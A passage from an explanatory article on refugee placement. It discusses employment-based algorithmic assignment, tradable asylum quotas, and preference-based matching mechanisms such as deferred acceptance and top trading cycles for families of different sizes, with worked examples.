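| Share of the first 36 months in work | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| An adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |
| An adult in work at any time in the 36 months | 60.9% | 2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |
| An adult in one job for at least six months | 40.2% | 5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |

The first row shows the main outcome in the plan the researchers registered before receiving any employment data. Its interval barely excludes zero. Counting individual adults instead of cases gives a gain of 1.95 points, with an interval that includes zero. The larger effects after 36 months and on longer jobs are encouraging, but neither measure was in the plan.

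The researchers found no detectable effect in the trial for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but a gain of 3.9 points in the main outcome for those placed in 2022 and 2023. Their explanation is that models trained on data from before the pandemic predicted employment poorly when restaurants and hotels, which employ many refugees, had closed. This is plausible, and the researchers had warned of the problem in their plan, but they had not specified the comparison between years in advance, so the estimate for the whole period is safer to rely on.

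The 2018 study predicted that the share of refugees in Switzerland in work in their third year would rise by 11 percentage points. The most comparable figure from the trial is 4.6 points, a little under half, but the trial's algorithm had a harder task because it had to respect nationality quotas, handle cases one at a time and do without information on education or work experience. For 2022 and 2023, the deployed models predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the main outcome, slightly less than the measured gain, so there is no sign of the winner's curse in those years.

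Even a modest gain may be worthwhile because the method costs little to run. Bansak and colleagues assume a running cost of 50 Swiss francs per adult and estimate that the government gains about 1,300 francs net over three years through lower support payments and higher contributions. The estimate excludes the cost of developing the software. For comparison, a Danish reform that added about 430 hours of language training raised employment by 4.2 percentage points.

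The people who developed the method also ran the trial, but random assignment, blinding and official employment records gave them little opportunity to influence the outcome. It is less clear how far the results apply to other countries. Only 16 per cent of the adults were women, and more than half were Afghan. Refugees in the United States can also move whenever they like, while Swiss law restricts moves between cantons, so only about 5 per cent of the cases in the usual-placement group had anyone who left their canton within three years.

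Governments or agencies have also piloted such tools in the Netherlands and Canada. In the United States, the fall in admissions since early 2025 has left far fewer families to place. This reduces what any such software can achieve, since the gains from matching grow with the number of families and places. Past records also probably contain few families comparable to the Afrikaners who are due to get most of the admission places in fiscal 2027.

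### What the refugees know

None of these systems collects refugees' preferences about where to live. In the example, the assignment with the highest expected employment is the one that deferred acceptance produced, with Ada and Ben each in the other's favourite town. Both would prefer a swap, but it would reduce the expected number of jobs from 1.3 to 1.1, so the software would not select it.

Ada and Ben may have good reasons that the data don't include. The Swiss models used sex, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and language. A refugee also knows what work they can do, whether they need a particular place of worship or a friend nearby, and how likely they are to stay.

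The Somali refugees who moved to Lewiston, Maine, show how this can matter. The example comes from Mark Hetfield, who led the agency that uses Annie MOORE. Because the town's economy was weak, a forecast of early employment would have given an agency little reason to send them there. An agency that had never sent Somalis there would have had no records showing that they might do well. And since American agencies report employment only at 90 days, a family that found work quickly and moved to Lewiston in its fourth month would still count as a success for the town where it was first placed.

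In 2018, Bansak and colleagues argued that outcome-based placement could start at once with existing records, whereas preference-based schemes lacked systematic data on what refugees want and would need extensive political coordination. Placement officers could still overrule the software when they knew something it had left out. Refugees may also know very little about the towns on offer, and Åslund and Rooth raise the possibility that people choose badly because they don't realise how much local conditions matter.

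Bansak and colleagues also use the Swiss trial to make an argument from fairness. The method shifted the whole distribution of employment upwards, so they suggest that refugees who didn't know their own circumstances would have reason to prefer its job prospects. This is a reasonable argument about jobs, but it doesn't show that refugees would prefer the placements overall, because the trial didn't measure whether people liked where they lived. The trial also can't identify individuals who did worse than they would have under the usual procedure.

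The lack of data is a weaker defence, since agencies could ask families to rank places before they travel. Families' limited knowledge of towns is a better reason to inform them than to leave out their views. Damm's results on earnings show that wanting to live near compatriots need not conflict with finding work.

The 2018 study suggested that, if preferences became available, the software could maximise a weighted average of preferences and predicted success. Families could then once again gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose a first choice earns 100 points, a second choice 50 and a third choice none, and the software adds these points to the percentages in the table. If everyone is honest, Ada gets Lake, Ben gets Hill and Cleo gets Port, for a total of 310. If Cleo falsely ranks Lake above Hill, the highest total is 320, with Ada in Port, Ben in Hill and Cleo in Lake. Cleo gets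 her true second choice instead of her last, and Ada drops from her first choice to her last. Later proposals instead let families either trade places from an initial assignment based on predicted employment or choose in turn, subject to a minimum level of predicted employment.

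## First proposals to let refugees rank countries and towns

The first detailed proposals to ask refugees where they wanted to go concerned countries, not towns. Every country that wants refugees to be safe benefits when any country protects them, but the country that takes them in bears most of the cost, so each government is tempted to leave the job to others. To address this, Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport (2011), in *Tradable Immigration Quotas*, suggested that governments trade their obligations for money and that migrants then rank the countries that had places.

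### A market in quotas, then a match

Governments first agree on a total number of people and on a quota for each country. A country can then pay others to take part of its quota, or earn money by taking more. Write c(m) for a country's net cost of hosting m people, m₀ for its quota and p for the market price per person. The government chooses m to minimise

c(m) − p(m − m₀),

which means accepting people until the next one would cost more than p. Every country faces the same price, so the last person accepted costs the same everywhere, and no transfer between countries could lower the total cost.

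Suppose countries A and B must host 100 refugees and start with quotas of 50 each. Each extra refugee costs A 100 euros times the number it already hosts, and costs B 300 euros times the number it already hosts. The market settles at 7,500 euros per person, with 75 refugees in A and 25 in B. B pays A 187,500 euros and saves 281,250 in hosting costs, while A's hosting costs rise by 156,250. If the quotas had been 90 for A and 10 for B, A would have paid B instead, but A would still have hosted 75 refugees and B 25.

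A central planner could not easily work this out, because only the governments know their costs. Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport simulated a market in 140,140 visas for migrants from poor countries, using two measures of hostility to immigration. Japan started with a quota of 17,423. Under one measure, other countries would pay Japan to take 23,242 people. Under the other, Japan would pay other countries so that it took only 3,705. The researchers concluded that such costs cannot be calculated from existing data, and that a market would reveal them.

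After the market sets how many people each country takes, the matching stage determines who goes where. Each person ranks the countries and can mark some as unacceptable. Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport gave two reasons why countries do not rank people in this version. First, no stable mechanism can make it safe for countries that each accept many people to report their preferences honestly. Second, countries' preferences probably overlap with those of the migrants, who tend to prefer places where they share a language or have compatriots.

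For people with no claim to a place anywhere, the mechanism is serial dictatorship with a random picking order. But refugees are already staying somewhere. In *Tradable Refugee-admission Quotas and EU Asylum Policy*, Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport gave refugees the endowment they otherwise lack by treating the right to remain in a refugee camp, or in the EU country of first asylum, like a tenant's right to a room. They then applied "You request my house – I get your turn", the version of top trading cycles (TTC) for a mixture of tenants and newcomers.

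How useful an endowment is for trading depends on where it is. Under the EU's Dublin rules, the country where an asylum seeker first enters is generally responsible for the claim. A refugee in Italy with family in Greece could swap with a refugee in Greece who has family in Italy. But hardly anyone would ask for a place in a camp, so the right to stay in one protects its holder from an unwanted move but is of little use for trading. For people coming from camps, the mechanism therefore works much like serial dictatorship.

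If refugees can avoid a country, its government could offer many places, collect the money, and then make the country so unwelcoming that few people came. The proposal therefore pays countries for the people they actually host. If only 15 refugees were willing to go to B, it would have to pay another 75,000 euros for the ten empty places. This gives an unpopular country a reason to become more attractive.

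In *Trade immigration quotas*, Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport (2014) later let the matching stage take account of countries' preferences over types of migrant as well. The economist Martin Hagen has since shown that tradable quotas do not generally maximise the host countries' combined welfare, because migration affects other countries in more complicated ways than pollution does, and that matching increases the welfare loss. He also found new arguments for combining the market with matching. In *Can market mechanisms solve the refugee crisis?*, he and Fernández-Huertas Moraga acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the combination in practice.

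### States that rank refugees, towns that rank needs

Jones and Teytelboym (2017), in *The International Refugee Match*, wanted to keep the matching but drop the payments, objecting that the market could make poor countries pay rich ones. In a simulation for the Syrian crisis by Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport, Hungary started with a quota of 1,100 refugees and paid to reduce it to one, while Britain, Ireland and Denmark started with quotas of zero and received money for taking refugees.

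In their own scheme, each household ranks every participating country. Each state ranks the refugees, either with a points system or by sorting them into priority classes and drawing lots within each class. The states agree in advance on which criteria they may use. A state could favour people who speak its language or have waited longest, for example, but not people of a particular religion.

Jones and Teytelboym replace the fines for empty places with minimum quotas that add up to the total number of refugees. If households must rank every country and states may not refuse anyone outright, every refugee gets a place. A government that cannot change how many refugees it receives gains nothing by being unpleasant to refugees, and has to appeal to the ones it most wants. But some families will get a country near the bottom of their list, and may then move on illegally or withdraw and hope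 for a better result in the next round.

Jones and Teytelboym leave the choice of algorithm to the states, because no mechanism can guarantee stability and efficiency while also making it safe to rank honestly. They suggest that the choice should depend on what the states' rankings of refugees mean. If states publicly promise priority to certain groups, passing over someone in a higher group looks arbitrary, so stability matters. If states rank refugees by their own preferences, there is a good case for giving up stability. A hospital and a doctor who dislike their matches can make a private deal, but a refugee who has status in one country would find it hard to get status in another.

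Strategy-proofness covers only the refugees' rankings of countries. Refugees could still enter a higher priority class by claiming a qualification they don't have, though waiting time is harder to fake. States could also keep their priorities secret, but then nobody could check whether the states had followed them.

Jones and Teytelboym write in Forced Migration Review's *‘Matching’ refugees* that they soon came to think placement within a country was just as pressing. In their local scheme, families rank towns and towns rank categories of need. They designed it for Britain, which had promised to resettle 20,000 Syrians by 2020 and had about 350 local authorities that could host them. Central government would decide which categories were allowed, and each authority would rank them. An area with a hospital for tropical diseases might put patients with those diseases first. Ranking individual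 refugees would take too long, and a hostile council could use their surnames to guess their religion or ethnicity.

Jones and Teytelboym had two main reasons for respecting local priorities. First, towns differ in the help they can give, and local officials often know more about this than central government does. Second, host communities need to feel consulted. Under Britain's earlier dispersal policy, residents complained that they had not been consulted, tensions led the government to suspend placements in six areas in 2004, and many local communities refused to take part in further contracts.

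Few families could sensibly rank 350 places, so the government would give each family a shorter list of areas that could meet its essential needs, with information about each. Alternatively, families could say which features they wanted, such as good schools or low crime, and a computer could infer a ranking.

Jones and Teytelboym consider feasibility, safety and efficiency more important than stability in the local scheme, because the law could stop a council from dropping one family in favour of another. They discuss two procedures, deferred acceptance (DA) and TTC. Only TTC has all three properties, although they do not formally choose it. They concede that refugees may find it unfair to miss out on a town where they had higher priority.

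The shortlists would stop a patient from trading into a town without the right hospital. But a patient could still trade first priority in the hospital town to a healthy family, leaving a second patient without a place there. This is the kind of trade that worried Boston's officials.

### Deferred acceptance and trading cycles compared

The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen compared the two procedures for asylum most directly in a 2016 poster, *Matching asylum*. He considered two models in which countries have quotas and each refugee is matched to at most one country. The models differ in what the countries' lists mean.

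In the college admissions model, countries rank refugees as they wish. The countries' satisfaction counts towards efficiency, and they may gain by misreporting their preferences. In the school choice model, a higher institution such as the UN refugee agency sets the countries' priorities, using criteria such as urgency, language and dependants already in the country. Only the refugees' satisfaction counts, and countries have no preferences to misreport.

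| Model and procedure | Strategy-proof for everyone who reports | Stable | Pareto-efficient | Pareto-efficient for refugees alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions, DA with refugees proposing | No | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| College admissions, DA with countries proposing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| School choice, DA with refugees proposing | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Weakly |
| School choice, DA with countries proposing | No | Yes | No | No |
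| School choice, TTC | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An assignment is weakly Pareto efficient for refugees if no other assignment would make every refugee better off, though another might help some without hurting the rest. When countries propose in the college admissions model, deferred acceptance (DA) produces the stable assignment that is best for the countries, not the refugees.

The same assignment can be efficient in one model and inefficient in the other. In the three-town example, Ada and Ben would both gain by swapping the towns that DA gave them, so the assignment is inefficient in the school choice model. But Hill ranks Ada above Ben, and Lake ranks Ben above Ada. If these rankings expressed real preferences, the swap would make both towns worse off, and the assignment would be efficient.

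Van Basshuysen first rejected two of the five combinations. DA with refugees proposing in the college admissions model makes it too easy for countries to manipulate the outcome. Refugees can manipulate DA with countries proposing in the school choice model, which is also inefficient. He had doubts about DA with countries proposing in the college admissions model, which is how he read the proposal by Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport, because governments can still gain by lying and probably understand the procedure better than refugees do. He recommended the school choice model with either TTC or DA with refugees proposing, depending on whether efficiency or stability matters more.

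A year later, *Towards a Fair Distribution Mechanism for Asylum* (van Basshuysen, 2017) argued for DA because it is stable. Under TTC, van Basshuysen argued, refugees in the same camp could compare their priorities and discover that someone with a weaker claim got the country they wanted. They might then appeal in court or disappear before the transfer. Governments could also ask why priorities were collected if trades could override them. These predictions are reasonable, and New Orleans officials had similar trouble explaining TTC to parents, but he had no experimental evidence that refugees would accept one procedure more readily than the other.

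He did have evidence about letting countries choose. In 2015 the EU set out to move 160,000 asylum seekers from Greece and Italy to other member states. Governments could express preferences about whom they received, but refugees could not say where they wanted to go. Fewer than 25,000 people had moved by July 2017. Many had disappeared after learning their destination. This also casts doubt on Jones and Teytelboym's view that an unstable assignment would hold. The European Commission complained that most governments were using their preferences to exclude people instead of finding suitable matches.

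### When following preferences leaves places empty

Preferences can also reduce the number of people who get protection. In an example by van Basshuysen, country 1 has two places and country 2 has one. Refugees 1 and 2 prefer country 2 but would accept either. Refugee 3 can accept only country 2, perhaps because country 1 persecutes people of her religion. Country 1 ranks the refugees 1, 2, 3 and country 2 ranks them 2, 1, 3.

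Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles both put refugee 1 in country 1 and refugee 2 in country 2. Refugee 3 gets no place, although country 1 still has one free. If refugees 1 and 2 both went to country 1, refugee 3 could go to country 2 and all three would have protection. Van Basshuysen argues that in such a case protecting more people should come before satisfying preferences.

The conflict disappears if every refugee finds every country acceptable and every country finds every refugee acceptable. Under DA, a refugee left without a place would then have applied to every country, so no country could have room left. But it would be wrong to require refugees to accept every country unless all the participating countries respected their rights.

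Andersson and Lars Ehlers avoided the conflict in the narrower problem of assigning refugee families to private landlords in Sweden, where ordinary accommodation had almost run out in 2015 and 2016. As van Basshuysen explains, their mechanism finds a stable assignment that also houses as many families as possible. This works because the preferences on both sides depend only on shared languages and family size, and are related in a particular way. Refugees choosing between countries care about much more, so the result does not directly apply to them.

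Sayedahmed (2022), in *Centralized refugee matching mechanisms with hierarchical priority classes*, studied two algorithms for a model in which families and countries both have preferences, but countries must sort families into a fixed hierarchy of classes. This hierarchy can conflict with a government's own preferences. Suppose the rules put urgent medical cases above French speakers, but a country prefers French speakers. The country may then have to turn away a French-speaking family even though both would prefer to be matched with each other.

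Sayedahmed finds that forced classes create such pairs, and that some families can be stuck in a low class in every country. This makes it more important to consider what the families want. Jones and Teytelboym's local scheme includes a separate quota for each category, but Sayedahmed suggests that countries might be more willing to take part if the classes came without such quotas.

Caspari and Khanna (2024), in *Asylum Assignment and Burden-Sharing*, also combine asylum seekers' preferences with member states' priorities and capacities, and add waiting times and the states' commitments to share the burden. In their mechanism, asylum seekers make the proposals. The main result assumes that every asylum seeker counts as an equal burden.

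### Objections to matching by preference

Ranking refugees gives states a new way to turn people away. Jones and Teytelboym reply that states already hold nearly all the power, and that refugees would at least gain a choice among several acceptable countries. The scheme works less well if almost all refugees want to go to the same country, because its government can then pick whom it likes. Jones and Teytelboym consider this unlikely and point to school places in Boston, where 43 to 66 per cent of pupils got their first choice and nobody got one of their bottom three.

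Van Basshuysen is less confident that refugees would rank countries differently, because almost a third of first-time asylum applicants in the EU in 2015 came from Syria, and people from one country tend to follow the same family and community ties. If 100 refugees all prefer a rich country to a poor one, the poor country's ranking makes no difference to whom it gets. He suggests that the rich country could give priority to humanitarian need and the poor one to job prospects, so that the poor country would receive more people who can work. Neither side had good data on how refugees would rank countries.

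Letting governments rank refugees may also make exclusion look respectable. Jones and Teytelboym answer that a common system would expose governments' criteria to challenge by courts and the public, and that a high rank can reflect greater need. Some governments in central Europe were already saying that they would take only Christians. But a government can use a permitted criterion, such as mother tongue, to select by a forbidden one, such as ethnicity. It could also discourage applications from people it was not allowed to rank lower. Having an outside body set the priorities, as van Basshuysen proposes, would do more to prevent the use of such substitute criteria than to stop governments from discouraging applications.

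Talk of trading raises the worry that refugees will be treated as goods. The worry applies most directly to the quota market, where governments pay to receive fewer people. Jones and Teytelboym say that matching involves no money and needs both sides to agree, so it no more treats people as goods than marriage or public education does. Their point about agreement is weaker when minimum quotas send a family to the country it ranked last. Another defence of TTC is that the refugees themselves exchange claims to places.

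According to researchers interviewed by the Immigration Policy Lab (2019), officials who run resettlement fear that refugees who state a preference will expect to get their first choice. They also worry that collecting the rankings would cost money and might provoke a political backlash.

None of these schemes works unless governments take part. Jones and Teytelboym suggest that willing states could start without the others, which would join once they saw that participants were getting the refugees they preferred. This might persuade governments that want particular refugees, but it is unlikely to persuade those that don't want any.

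Fines have problems too. One EU proposal would have charged countries 250,000 euros for each place they left empty. Van Basshuysen points out that if the money paid for places elsewhere, refugees could gain by falsely calling a country unacceptable. He would rather move responsibility for asylum to a higher level of government. Yet after the EU's highest court rejected a challenge by Hungary and Slovakia to the 2015 relocation scheme in September 2017, Hungary's prime minister said the ruling would not change his country's policy.

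Britain's Syrian scheme was also voluntary for local authorities. Jones and Teytelboym estimated that hosting a refugee cost about £2,000 more than the government had budgeted, and proposed two ways of varying the payments. A government with a fixed budget could pay most for the first few refugees in each area and less for later ones, which would encourage many authorities to take a few people each. A government with a fixed number of refugees to place could pay more for each additional person, so that fewer authorities would take larger groups.

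## Trading cycles for families of different sizes

In the mechanisms described so far, every applicant takes up one place. But a couple with four children takes up six places in a town and perhaps four in its schools, and the family has to stay together. In *Refugee Resettlement* (2016), Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym adapted matching mechanisms to these conditions. Teytelboym and Will Jones had already proposed local refugee matching, but without a formal model.

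The 2016 draft had seven mechanisms. Delacrétaz and two colleagues cut these to four in a 2019 working paper, which contains most of the results below, and published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2023. Two of the four mechanisms use trading cycles and are designed only to serve families' preferences. The other two, covered in the next section, are forms of deferred acceptance that respect local priorities.

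### Families, services and limits

The model has a set of families, a set of towns and a list of services. Family g needs ν(g, s) units of service s, and town ℓ can provide κ(ℓ, s) units. The town can accommodate a group of families G if

Σ ν(g, s) ≤ κ(ℓ, s), summing over the families g in G,

for every service s. A service can be anything that runs out, such as beds, school places, language classes or support for a rare illness. It can also be a political limit, such as a maximum number of refugees from one region. Each family goes to one town as a whole or gets no place, which every family likes least. Families rank the towns, and each town has a list of local priorities. School choice is the special case with one service, of which every pupil needs one unit.

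Delacrétaz and colleagues think the school choice model is good enough for matching refugees to countries, because a country can host almost any family until its quota is full. But a town may have plenty of beds and only one place at a clinic, so it's hard to tell from a headcount which families it can take.

The following example uses their needs and limits, with bedrooms and school places as the two services. East has 4 bedrooms and 2 school places. West has 4 bedrooms and 3 school places.

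| Family | Bedrooms | School places | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | East |
| B | 1 | 0 | East |
| C | 1 | 1 | West |
| D | 1 | 2 | West |
| E | 2 | 1 | West |

All five families fit if A and D go to East and the others go to West.

### Trading when nobody holds a place

The 2019 paper calls its first mechanism Multidimensional Top Trading Cycles. The published version describes the limits as "knapsack" constraints, after the problem of packing items into a bag that can hold only so much, and the procedure also goes by the name Knapsack Top Trading Cycles. It differs from the school version mainly in how it keeps track of capacity:

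1. Each town permanently rejects every family that it can't accommodate alongside the families already placed there.
2. Every family without a place points to its favourite among the towns that haven't rejected it.
3. Every town points to the highest family on its list that has no place yet and that the town hasn't rejected.
4. Wherever the pointers form a closed loop, each family in the loop gets the town it is pointing to. The rest start again from step 1.

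Suppose East's list begins E, D, A and West's begins B, C. In round one, E points to West, West points to B, B points to East and East points to E. So E goes to West and B goes to East. In round two, C and West point to each other, so C goes to West. West now has one bedroom and one school place left, but D needs two school places. In round three, D therefore points to East, which is pointing to D, and goes there. East has two bedrooms left and A needs three, so A gets no place.

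The outcome is Pareto-efficient, even though three bedrooms in different towns are still empty. D can't fit in West alongside C and E, and every assignment that houses all five families denies B, C or E its first choice. If East ranked A above D, A would take East's last three bedrooms and D would have nowhere to go. Under Pareto efficiency, one family's gain never outweighs another's loss, so moving B to its second choice doesn't count as an improvement, even if it saves A from having no place.

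The proof of efficiency again goes round by round. Suppose another assignment left nobody worse off. The families placed in round one have their favourite among all the towns that could ever take them, so they would be in the same towns under the other assignment. Any town that a family placed in round two prefers to its own had too little room left for it after round one. The families placed there in round one would still be there, so the town still couldn't take it. The same reasoning covers every later round.

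The mechanism is strategy-proof, and the argument adds one step to Roth's proof for Gale's original mechanism. In Roth's proof, Dana can safely ask for her favourite house first because any chain of pointers leading to her stays in place until she leaves. Here the proof must also show that the towns in the chain don't fill up while she waits. A town accepts a family only through a loop that contains the family the town is pointing to. If the chain leads to Dana, any such loop also contains her, so none of these towns can give away any room before she leaves.

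The towns' lists determine only the order in which towns point to families, and neither property depends on that order. A high rank on a town's list also protects a family less than it would protect a student in school choice. Suppose the town of Birch has two places and ranks Ines and Jamal, two single people, above the Karims, a couple. If these were school seats, Ines and Jamal would each be guaranteed one. But suppose Ines wants to go to Cedar, which ranks the Karims first, and the Karims want Birch. Ines trades with the Karims, who fill both places in Birch and leave none for Jamal.

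An agency that doesn't care about local priorities can let families choose in turn, which is simpler and has the same guarantees. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that this method is Pareto-efficient under any limits on who can go where, as long as each choice is compatible with the earlier ones, and that no group can gain by lying about its preferences. The picking order can depend on what earlier families chose. The argument for trading cycles is therefore weak unless families already hold places they could lose.

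### Starting from an existing assignment

A resettlement agency could use its existing methods to find the assignment with the highest predicted employment, for example with the Annie MOORE software. It could then treat each family's assigned place as its endowment and ask families to rank the towns. An individually rational mechanism would move a family only to a town it ranks above its assigned one. Because every family would start with a place, none could be left without one, as family A was.

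Delacrétaz and colleagues suggest that agencies may want such a baseline because they have goals of their own, such as employment, or because they don't fully trust the rankings they collect. A baseline would also let agencies add preferences to their existing system without replacing it.

Trading from an endowment is harder because the towns start out full. Suppose Ines and Jamal hold the two places in Birch, and the Karims hold the two places in Cedar. Ines and Jamal both prefer Cedar, and the Karims prefer Birch.

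If Ines swaps with the Karims, Birch has to house Jamal and the Karims, which makes three people in two places. A swap between Jamal and the Karims fails for the same reason. But if all three families move at once, everyone fits and is better off. Trading cycles can't produce this exchange, because a town points to one family at a time, so a cycle never moves two families out of the same town.

### Exchanges one family at a time

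Delacrétaz and colleagues therefore looked at a narrower set of exchanges, which they call Pareto-improving chains. A chain is a sequence of distinct families and towns,

(f1, ℓ1, f2, ℓ2, …, fn, ℓn).

Family f1 moves to ℓ1, which it prefers to its current town. Family f2 leaves ℓ1 for ℓ2, which it prefers, then f3 leaves ℓ2 for ℓ3, and so on. Each town must have room for the arriving family once the one family in the chain has left. The chain is closed if the last family moves into the town that f1 left, and open if the last family moves to a town that has enough room without anyone leaving.

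An assignment is chain-efficient if no such chain exists. This is the same as Pareto efficiency when every family takes up exactly one place, but weaker when some families are larger. The starting assignment in the example with Ines, Jamal and the Karims is chain-efficient, even though all of them would gladly move.

### Why no mechanism can promise an improvement

In the housing market, exactly one mechanism is strategy-proof, Pareto-efficient and individually rational, but no mechanism has all three properties when families differ in size. Delacrétaz and colleagues proved that this impossibility holds even if Pareto efficiency is weakened to chain efficiency.

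Their counterexample needs only one service, such as places for people, and no family larger than two. The example now includes another couple, the Lopezes, and two more towns, Ash and Dale. Ash has one place, which is empty, and the other towns have two each.

| Family | Size | Starts in | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | Birch | Cedar, Ash, Birch |
| Jamal | 1 | Birch | Dale, Ash, Birch |
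| The Karims | 2 | Cedar | Birch, Cedar |
| The Lopezes | 2 | Dale | Birch, Dale |

A couple can move into Birch only if Ines and Jamal both leave. One of them can take the empty place in Ash, which allows the other to swap with a couple. Only two assignments are both individually rational and chain-efficient:

- Ines goes to Cedar, Jamal to Ash and the Karims to Birch, while the Lopezes stay in Dale.
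- Jamal goes to Dale, Ines to Ash and the Lopezes to Birch, while the Karims stay in Cedar.

Suppose the mechanism chooses the assignment that sends Ines to Ash. She can falsely claim that she prefers Birch to Ash. If she stayed in Birch, Jamal could move to Ash, and after that she could swap with the Karims, so leaving her in Birch would not be chain-efficient. The only assignment that still meets both conditions sends her to Cedar, her first choice. If the mechanism chooses the other assignment, Jamal can get Dale by lying in the same way, so one of them has a reason to lie in either case.

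Kawase (2026), in *Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints*, designed a version of trading cycles for limits with an exchange property. If a town could accommodate either of two groups, and one has more families than the other, some family from the larger group can be added to the smaller group without breaking the limit. An ordinary quota has this property if every family takes up one place, but may not if families differ in size. Ehlers and Yenmez (2026), in *Priority Blockers*, mention nested quotas as another case, such as a limit of 50 families of whom at most 10 may come from one region.

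Differences in family size can violate the exchange property. Birch can take either Ines and Jamal or the Karims, but it can't add either of the single people to the couple. Under limits with the exchange property, Kawase's mechanism is individually rational, Pareto-efficient and strategy-proof, even when families are indifferent between some towns. Together with an earlier impossibility result, this means that no wider class of town-by-town limits allows all three properties.

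### Asking for a single improvement

An agency might require much less, only that the mechanism make somebody better off, and nobody worse off, whenever that is possible. Delacrétaz and colleagues proved that no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee even this.

The next example has the same four families but leaves out Ash. Ines now ranks the towns Cedar, Dale, Birch, and Jamal ranks them Dale, Cedar, Birch. They must leave Birch together to make room for a couple, so they can both go to Cedar or both go to Dale. If the mechanism sends them to Cedar, Jamal can claim that he prefers Birch to Cedar. The only possible improvement is then for both to go to Dale, so he gets his first choice. If the mechanism sends them to Dale, Ines can get Cedar by claiming that she prefers Birch to Dale.

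Both improvements in this example need two families to move together. The agency could weaken its requirement again and ask for an improvement only when a chain exists, but even this is impossible if there is more than one service. In the counterexample, Birch has 4 bedrooms and 4 school places, while Cedar and Dale have 3 of each.

| Family | Bedrooms | School places | Starts in | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
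| 1 | 2 | 1 | Birch | Cedar, Birch |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Birch | Dale, Birch |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Cedar | Birch, Dale, Cedar |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Dale | Birch, Cedar, Dale |

Family 3 fits in Birch alongside family 1 but not family 2, because the town would run out of school places. Family 4 fits alongside family 2 but not family 1, because it would run out of bedrooms. That leaves three possible improvements:

- Families 3 and 4 swap, and each gets its second choice.
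- Family 2 goes to Dale, family 4 to Cedar and family 3 to Birch.
- Family 1 goes to Cedar, family 3 to Dale and family 4 to Birch.

If family 3 says it would rather stay in Cedar than go to Dale, the only remaining exchange sends it to Birch. If family 4 refuses Cedar, the only remaining exchange sends that family to Birch. They can't both have Birch, so whatever the mechanism does with honest rankings, at least one of them would do better by lying.

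This example works because family 3 needs more school places than family 4 but fewer bedrooms. Needs are monotonic if this never happens, meaning that a family that needs more of one service than another family also needs at least as much of every other service. With a single service, needs are always monotonic.

The theorems rule out guarantees that cover every possible set of families and towns, but they don't establish how often those guarantees would fail for real families. A strategy-proof mechanism might still find many improvements in practice, though testing this requires data.

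### The difficulty of finding improvements

Even an agency that knew what every family wanted might struggle to find out whether its assignment could be improved. Delacrétaz and colleagues suspected this in 2016. Aziz, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Stability and Pareto Optimality in Refugee Allocation Matchings*, proved that testing an assignment for Pareto efficiency is coNP-complete, even with one service. Anyone can quickly check a proposed improvement, but with every known method for establishing whether one exists, the computing time grows explosively with the number of families in the worst cases.

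The proof turns a well-known puzzle into a refugee placement problem. The puzzle is to divide a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. For example, the list might be 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, which add up to 40. In the placement problem, six families of these sizes fill a town with 40 places. Two other towns have 20 empty places each, and the six families don't mind which of the three towns they live in. A seventh family, with 40 members, has a place elsewhere but would prefer the full town.

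The large family can move only if the six others fit exactly into the two empty towns. They do, because 6 + 6 + 8 and 6 + 7 + 7 both make 20. An exact fit is easy to find with six numbers, but it can be extremely hard with hundreds. A fast method that could always determine whether the large family can move would also solve the puzzle, and computer scientists don't expect such a method to exist. Aziz and colleagues used a similar construction to show that, when families have strict rankings, it is just as hard to tell whether every family could gain at once.

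Finding a Pareto-efficient assignment is easy if rankings are strict, since families can choose in turn. It is harder to improve a given assignment without hurting anyone. Placing everyone can also be hard. *Parameterized Algorithms for Optimal Refugee Resettlement* (2024) points out that the problem of meeting all the towns' limits includes bin packing, which means fitting items of different sizes into a fixed number of containers.

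These results describe the worst cases, and real families have fewer than 40 members. An American agency places a small batch of families at a time, and Annie MOORE already solves optimisation problems with the same kinds of limits. Aziz and colleagues recommend general-purpose optimisation software for related problems. For refugee placement, computing time is probably a smaller obstacle than the incentive to lie, which faster computers would not remove.

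### Checking each loop before trading

Delacrétaz and colleagues responded with a cautious procedure, which they call Multidimensional Top Trading Cycles with Endowment. (The 2016 draft had a different one for the same purpose, Serial Multidimensional Top Trading Cycles.) It looks for loops as before but checks that each one is feasible before anybody moves:

1. Every family starts in the town of its endowment. Each town permanently rejects families that it can't accommodate alongside those whose places there are already final.
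2. Families and towns point as in the version without an endowment.
3. A loop is feasible if every town in it could accommodate the arriving family once the family the town is pointing to had left. All other families currently in the town count as staying.
4. If any loops are feasible, the families in them move and their new places become final. The others start again from step 1.
5. If no loop is feasible, the organiser picks a family that some town is pointing to, either at random or by a rule fixed in advance. A town permanently rejects this family if it couldn't accommodate it even after losing the family that the town is pointing to. If the family was pointing to a town that has now rejected it, everyone starts again from step 1. Otherwise the organiser picks another family and repeats this step.

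Suppose each town in the example of Ines, Jamal and the Karims points to its own families before outsiders. The Karims point to Birch, Birch points to Ines, Ines points to Cedar and Cedar points to the Karims. The loop isn't feasible, because Birch would have only one free place after Ines left. Under step 5, Birch rejects the Karims for good. They then point to Cedar, where they already are, and their place becomes final. Cedar is now full, so Ines and Jamal stay in Birch. The procedure returns the starting assignment, and the exchange that all three families wanted doesn't take place.

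Although the mechanism misses such opportunities, it is strategy-proof and individually rational. A family's own town never rejects it while its place is open, so it can always stay where it is. When a town rejects a family under step 5, it does so because it lacks room, and the family can't avoid the rejection by ranking the town differently. Checking a loop also takes little time. If every family starts without a place, every loop is feasible, so step 5 is never used and the result is the same as under the first mechanism.

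### When an improvement is certain

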